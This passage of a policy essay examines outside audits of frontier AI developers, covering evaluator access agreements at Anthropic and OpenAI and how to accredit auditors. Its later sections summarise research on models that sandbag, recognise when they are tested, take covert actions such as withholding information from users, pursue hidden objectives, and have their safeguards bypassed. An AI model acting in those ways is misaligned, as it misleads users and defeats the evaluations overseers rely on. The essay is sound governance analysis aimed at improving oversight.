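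1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still redact the reports, but evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
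3. The third tier has similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee. METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

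Anthropic compared the arrangement to federal examiners working inside large banks, though Anthropic, unlike a bank, could ask its examiners to leave. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get whole teams of examiners who follow methods refined over decades, while METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Krell still preferred having them there.

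METR's earlier work for Anthropic gives some reason to trust its independence. In May METR (2026) published a review of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had cited. Anthropic gave METR far more access five months later. In this one case, a developer did not shut out an evaluator that had criticised it, but METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a smaller one might lose access.

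A later METR report shows how much a developer's right to redact can matter even without a veto. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, in a project separate from the embedded team. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

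Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But both reasons favour the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one led Anthropic to remove a particular passage. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could at least say whether that evidence supported METR's conclusion.

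### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from employees, who know which records to ask for. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

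OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the exchange.

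Neither side has published enough to show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissal that it cannot disclose without naming the information involved. But other employees saw the company dismiss its main contact with an evaluator, and they may now say less to evaluators, whatever the reason. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, as would legal protection for developers' employees who answer an auditor's questions in good faith. California's AB 1405 protects only the auditors' own employees.

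### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. The agreement terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length, and from press reports. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

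| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential material |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
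| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, test results, safety documents and researchers | Findings, except about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

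Apollo has the most detailed terms. Its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. However, OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These can be good reasons, but OpenAI decides when they apply.

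METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

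Goodfire's researchers will also help to correct undesired behaviour in models. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Even so, an evaluator that a developer has tried to buy should at least disclose the offer.

Critics said the agreements broke Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees who fear dismissal are unlikely to make contact.

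Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. A pilot can be expected to have limits, and thezvi, though critical, welcomed the choice of evaluators. But none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the central task of an audit under the White House Accord. Because each evaluator sees only selected parts of the company, the programme probably belongs at AAL-1. Anthropic's arrangement with METR may come closer to AAL-2.

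### The board, the regulator and the public

Some secrecy is needed to keep findings from attackers and to let engineers speak frankly, but it can also hide a fault the company has failed to fix.

A board can read an unredacted report without much risk of a leak, and it can act at once. At OpenAI, the board's safety and security committee has formally asked the company to delay models twice, and its requests for information have delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, reports that committee member Zico Kolter said the company had not resisted. But it points out that outsiders know little about when or why the committee used this power. Directors also answer to a company that loses money when it delays a product. In the nuclear industry, INPO's confidential warnings to Philadelphia Electric's executives did not prevent the problems that closed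 Peach Bottom.

A regulator could read what a developer hides from its rivals, compare several companies and order changes. Giving a regulator this access would also answer most of McCandlish's argument, because an official can check the evidence without publishing it. Developers would be somewhat less candid with a regulator, as supporters of private accreditation warn. Illinois will receive the same redacted audit report as the public, but its officials would need the full report to judge whether the redactions were fair.

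Public findings put pressure on both the developer and the evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. If METR's May review had gone only to the board, outsiders could not have known that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic. A public report can leave out how an attack works and still state what the developer withheld and whether that affected the conclusions. The evaluator can publish the technical details once somebody has confirmed the fix. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the faults they found in its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

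Researchers who signed a September letter on standards for evaluators asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also asked for several evaluation groups at each company to have the same access as its own safety staff. Anthropic has given much of this access, though only to METR, and has no veto over what METR publishes. This weakens the claim that developers will grant access only if they control the report. Anthropic may be an unusual case, however, because it was preparing to go public while arguing that the industry should slow down.

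### Contract or legal right

Contracts have given evaluators the best access so far, including conversations whose candour no statute could compel. They also allowed OpenAI to go from promising "employee-like access" in September to offering access to approved staff and selected records in November, and nobody could hold it to the original promise. Each evaluator has different terms, so differences between two reports may come from differences between their contracts.

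A law could set minimum terms and leave the rest to the contracts. It could entitle an auditor to the records needed to check the claim under examination, private interviews with staff, and enough time to finish. It could also guarantee the auditor's right to say what the developer withheld. In October, METR proposed much of this for voluntary agreements, including private interviews and openness about access and redactions.

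The case for legally requiring developers to cooperate is strongest after a serious incident, because they then have the most to hide. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have refused to admit METR. A legal duty to preserve the records and admit an investigator would have removed that choice, and a public authority could have decided how many days the team needed.

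## Whether AI audits are mature enough to accredit

A legal right to see records and question staff helps only auditors who know how to use it, so anyone who vets auditors needs an agreed definition of good work. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, provides one for auditing in general. It sets out the roles of the company, the examiner and the people who rely on the result, and requires criteria for judging the company. BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, argues in its blog post *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that this structure suits AI and that only the AI-specific content is missing.

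How much of that content exists depends on what the auditor examines. An audit of a frontier developer can cover its risk management, its models' abilities, or the strength of its safeguards.

### How the company manages risk

The most widely agreed audit criteria cover how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should govern its AI. The organisation decides which activities its management system covers, assesses the risks, assigns responsibility, chooses controls from a list of 38 or adds its own, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results. It may leave out a listed control if it explains why. A certifier then checks the system, returns every year, and repeats the full assessment after three years.

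If a developer's procedure is to test every new model for hacking skills before release, the certifier would check the test records for a few models and find out who approved each release, so it could well discover a skipped test. It would not have to repeat the test, judge whether it was hard enough, or decide whether the managers had accepted too much risk. The developer also proposes the scope of the certificate, which might cover its commercial products but leave out the internal research in which this year's break-ins happened.

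ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. According to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, and many also developed AI.

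Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, has been assessing whether to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2025 seven were close to approval, including BSI and Schellman, and 12 more had applied. UKAS staff were watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. It is therefore already practical to accredit this kind of auditor. But UKAS checks the certifier's procedures and the certifier checks the developer's, and neither has to run a model.

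### What a model can do

The result of a capability test depends heavily on how the evaluator runs it. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*) had seven models attack simulated computer networks. When they raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. If a developer had promised to restrict any model that could complete 12 steps of such an attack, two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the restriction applied, because a model that managed 10 steps on the smaller budget might manage nearly 16 on the larger one.

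Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to significantly misestimate what a model can do. The estimate can be too low, or too high if an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until they fit one particular test.

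A model might also hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training the models on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an auditor using this method could wrongly accuse a developer.

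Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Both humans and models did better when the transcripts showed an agent, which is a problem for auditors because agents caused this year's break-ins. The models in the study are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at recognising tests.

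### Whether the safeguards work

Saying that a safeguard works usually means that nothing gets past it, so an auditor's finding depends on how hard someone tried to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against attempts to make models ignore their rules. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the defences.

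An audit's result depends on the auditor's time as well as skill. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. An audit limited to one hour would have failed the earlier model and passed the later one, though the institute defeated the safeguards of both.

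Developers also train models not to deceive, but this training can look more effective than it is if a model recognises when it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training that cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information from users, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning showed that it was aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and an auditor who reported only the accurate 0.4 per cent figure would mislead readers.

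There is also no agreed standard for keeping a model inside its test environment. In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries asked for an international body to write one and record failures, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Until then, they wanted developers to keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default.

### Britain's decision to wait

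The British government considered the timing of accreditation in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance firms:

- Professional certification or registration would cover individuals who show that they have the right skills.
- Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a firm's way of auditing for bias.
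- Accreditation would cover the firms themselves.

The government chose to start with individuals because it judged that the market was "not yet mature enough" for process certification or accreditation to deliver their full benefits. There were few technical standards, and firms' services were so varied that one set of requirements was unlikely to fit them all. Certifying a method could also imply a consensus that did not exist and make it harder for firms to change the method as practice improved.

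Certifying individual auditors raises the same problem, because an examiner also needs to know the right answers. The roadmap accepts that it might be premature to set up a regulated profession at once, so it begins with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and a list of the information they should expect from clients. A firm can also overrule a qualified auditor who works for it, and accrediting the firm would be more likely to catch this.

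The roadmap covers a market of 524 companies, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. Its objection about variety is weaker for frontier audits, where an accreditor would deal with a few evaluators and a short list of severe risks. The objection about missing standards is stronger. In 2026 a consortium took over the work, with BCS, the professional body for computing, leading on qualifications, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* from techUK. The national measurement laboratory and the AI Security Institute support the work on measurement.

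### Standards written by evaluators

The government institutes' guidance of July 2026 is the nearest thing to an official manual for outside evaluators. Its scope is deliberately narrow, covering how to choose an existing test, check that it measures what it should, elicit the model's ability, and record every change. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These make up most of a frontier audit. The guidance points to other documents on agents, including a protocol from METR, and the network may cover the omitted areas later.

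American officials have been cautious. The National Institute of Standards and Technology said in its outline for a draft standard on AI testing that methods were changing too fast for it to prescribe any, so it proposed a general framework for designing tests instead.

Evaluators have made more progress on reporting. The Evals-Consensus project published guidance in 2026 on how to build, document, maintain and report evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The project used a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. NTI (2026), a non-profit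 that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a working group on making biological test results comparable. These efforts would let an accreditor check whether an evaluator reported its work properly, but an evaluator could follow all of them and still run a weak test.

The letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September is more about independence than technique. Its signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They asked for editorial control and access, and for developers to rely on evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. An accreditor could apply that last requirement today, because checking whether an evaluator owns shares in a developer requires no new scientific methods.

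In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods, keep revising them as accounting boards do, and extend audits to the whole development process. They argue that writing more standards instead can do harm, because it produces inconsistent documents that people ignore and that soon become outdated. Senator McNerney made a related suggestion in September, asking countries and developers to create standards committees.

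A board would make somebody responsible for withdrawing a bad method, which none of the voluntary guidance does. But it would rely on the same small group of experts as the evaluators and developers, and its revisions would be binding only if a government or the developers agreed to follow them. SAFA, the developers' planned body, could become such a board by default, which would put the audited companies in charge of the audit methods.

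### Recognising auditors too early or too late

A state that recognises auditors too early may give official standing to methods that don't work. If California had required the original tests of those 12 defences, developers could have passed with safeguards that a determined attacker would defeat in more than nine attempts out of ten. Recognition also gives developers a reason to practise for the tests. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, plans to offer developers practice tests and official tests, followed by a risk label. Its tests are private, which helps, but a developer that tunes a model against the practice version may improve the model's score more than its safety.

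Early recognition can also favour established firms. The British roadmap cites a cybersecurity scheme in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. If designation cost $200,000 in fees and staff time, an evaluator with an annual income of $5 million would spend 4 per cent of it, while the expense would be negligible for a large accounting firm. The accounting firm would probably have better paperwork, though the small evaluator might be the only one able to find a hidden ability in a model. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, a shortage of approved assessors quickly led to a queue.

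Waiting to accredit also has a drawback, because developers are already writing the standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are frontier developers, published a report on when and how its members use outside assessments. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) then recommended that the government add separate guidance on advanced models, and cited the Forum's own reports as a record of current practice. In May 2026 OpenAI published its own guidance on outside evaluations, according to Spoiled Lunch's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Some of this work is useful, and nobody else knows the models as well. But auditors who follow a method written by the companies they audit are unlikely to check for problems those companies have not already looked for.

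Illinois's compulsory audits will begin in January 2028, whether or not anyone has settled what makes a good audit. They will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Freedman and Hadfield write in *Fortune* that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment to rely on.

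Recognising audit bodies too early does harm mainly when a scheme prescribes a fixed audit method or treats a pass as proof of safety. A government can start vetting auditors for honesty and independence without doing either.

### Testing the auditors

California's criteria are due in May 2027, long before audit methods will be settled. The state could make its first designations provisional and require every auditor to reapply after, say, two years. An evaluator with one frontier client would have completed only two audits by then, which is little evidence for judging its work. Officials may also hesitate to let a provisional approval lapse when few other auditors could take over, as the EU did when it extended old medical device certificates. Provisional status would work better if officials had to observe at least one full audit before confirming an auditor's designation.

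Frequent revision would help keep the audit criteria useful. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, while developers release new models every few months. But if the tests change every six months, auditors cannot tell whether a developer's safeguards have improved since the last audit. To allow comparison, they could repeat some old tests alongside the new ones. They would also need the developer to keep its old models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the disappearance of earlier versions among the main reasons researchers cannot reproduce each other's results.

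The remaining possibility is to judge the auditor's competence and leave the choice of test open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already takes a similar approach, requiring evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Competence is hard to judge from qualifications, but an accreditor can test it directly. For example, laboratories that analyse blood or water routinely receive samples whose contents the test organiser knows, and report what they find.

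In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An accreditor that tested auditors this way would have to give every applicant the same access, or the results would reflect access instead of skill.

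An accreditor could give each applicant ten models, any number of which might hide an ability, and require at least nine correct verdicts. An applicant who tossed a coin for each model would pass about 1 per cent of the time. The sandbagging study suggests that good evaluators might fail too. If they did, the accreditor would have to approve auditors for particular tasks, as accreditors of laboratories do. It might approve one firm to audit management and another to test hacking skills, but not yet approve any firm to certify that a model isn't hiding abilities.
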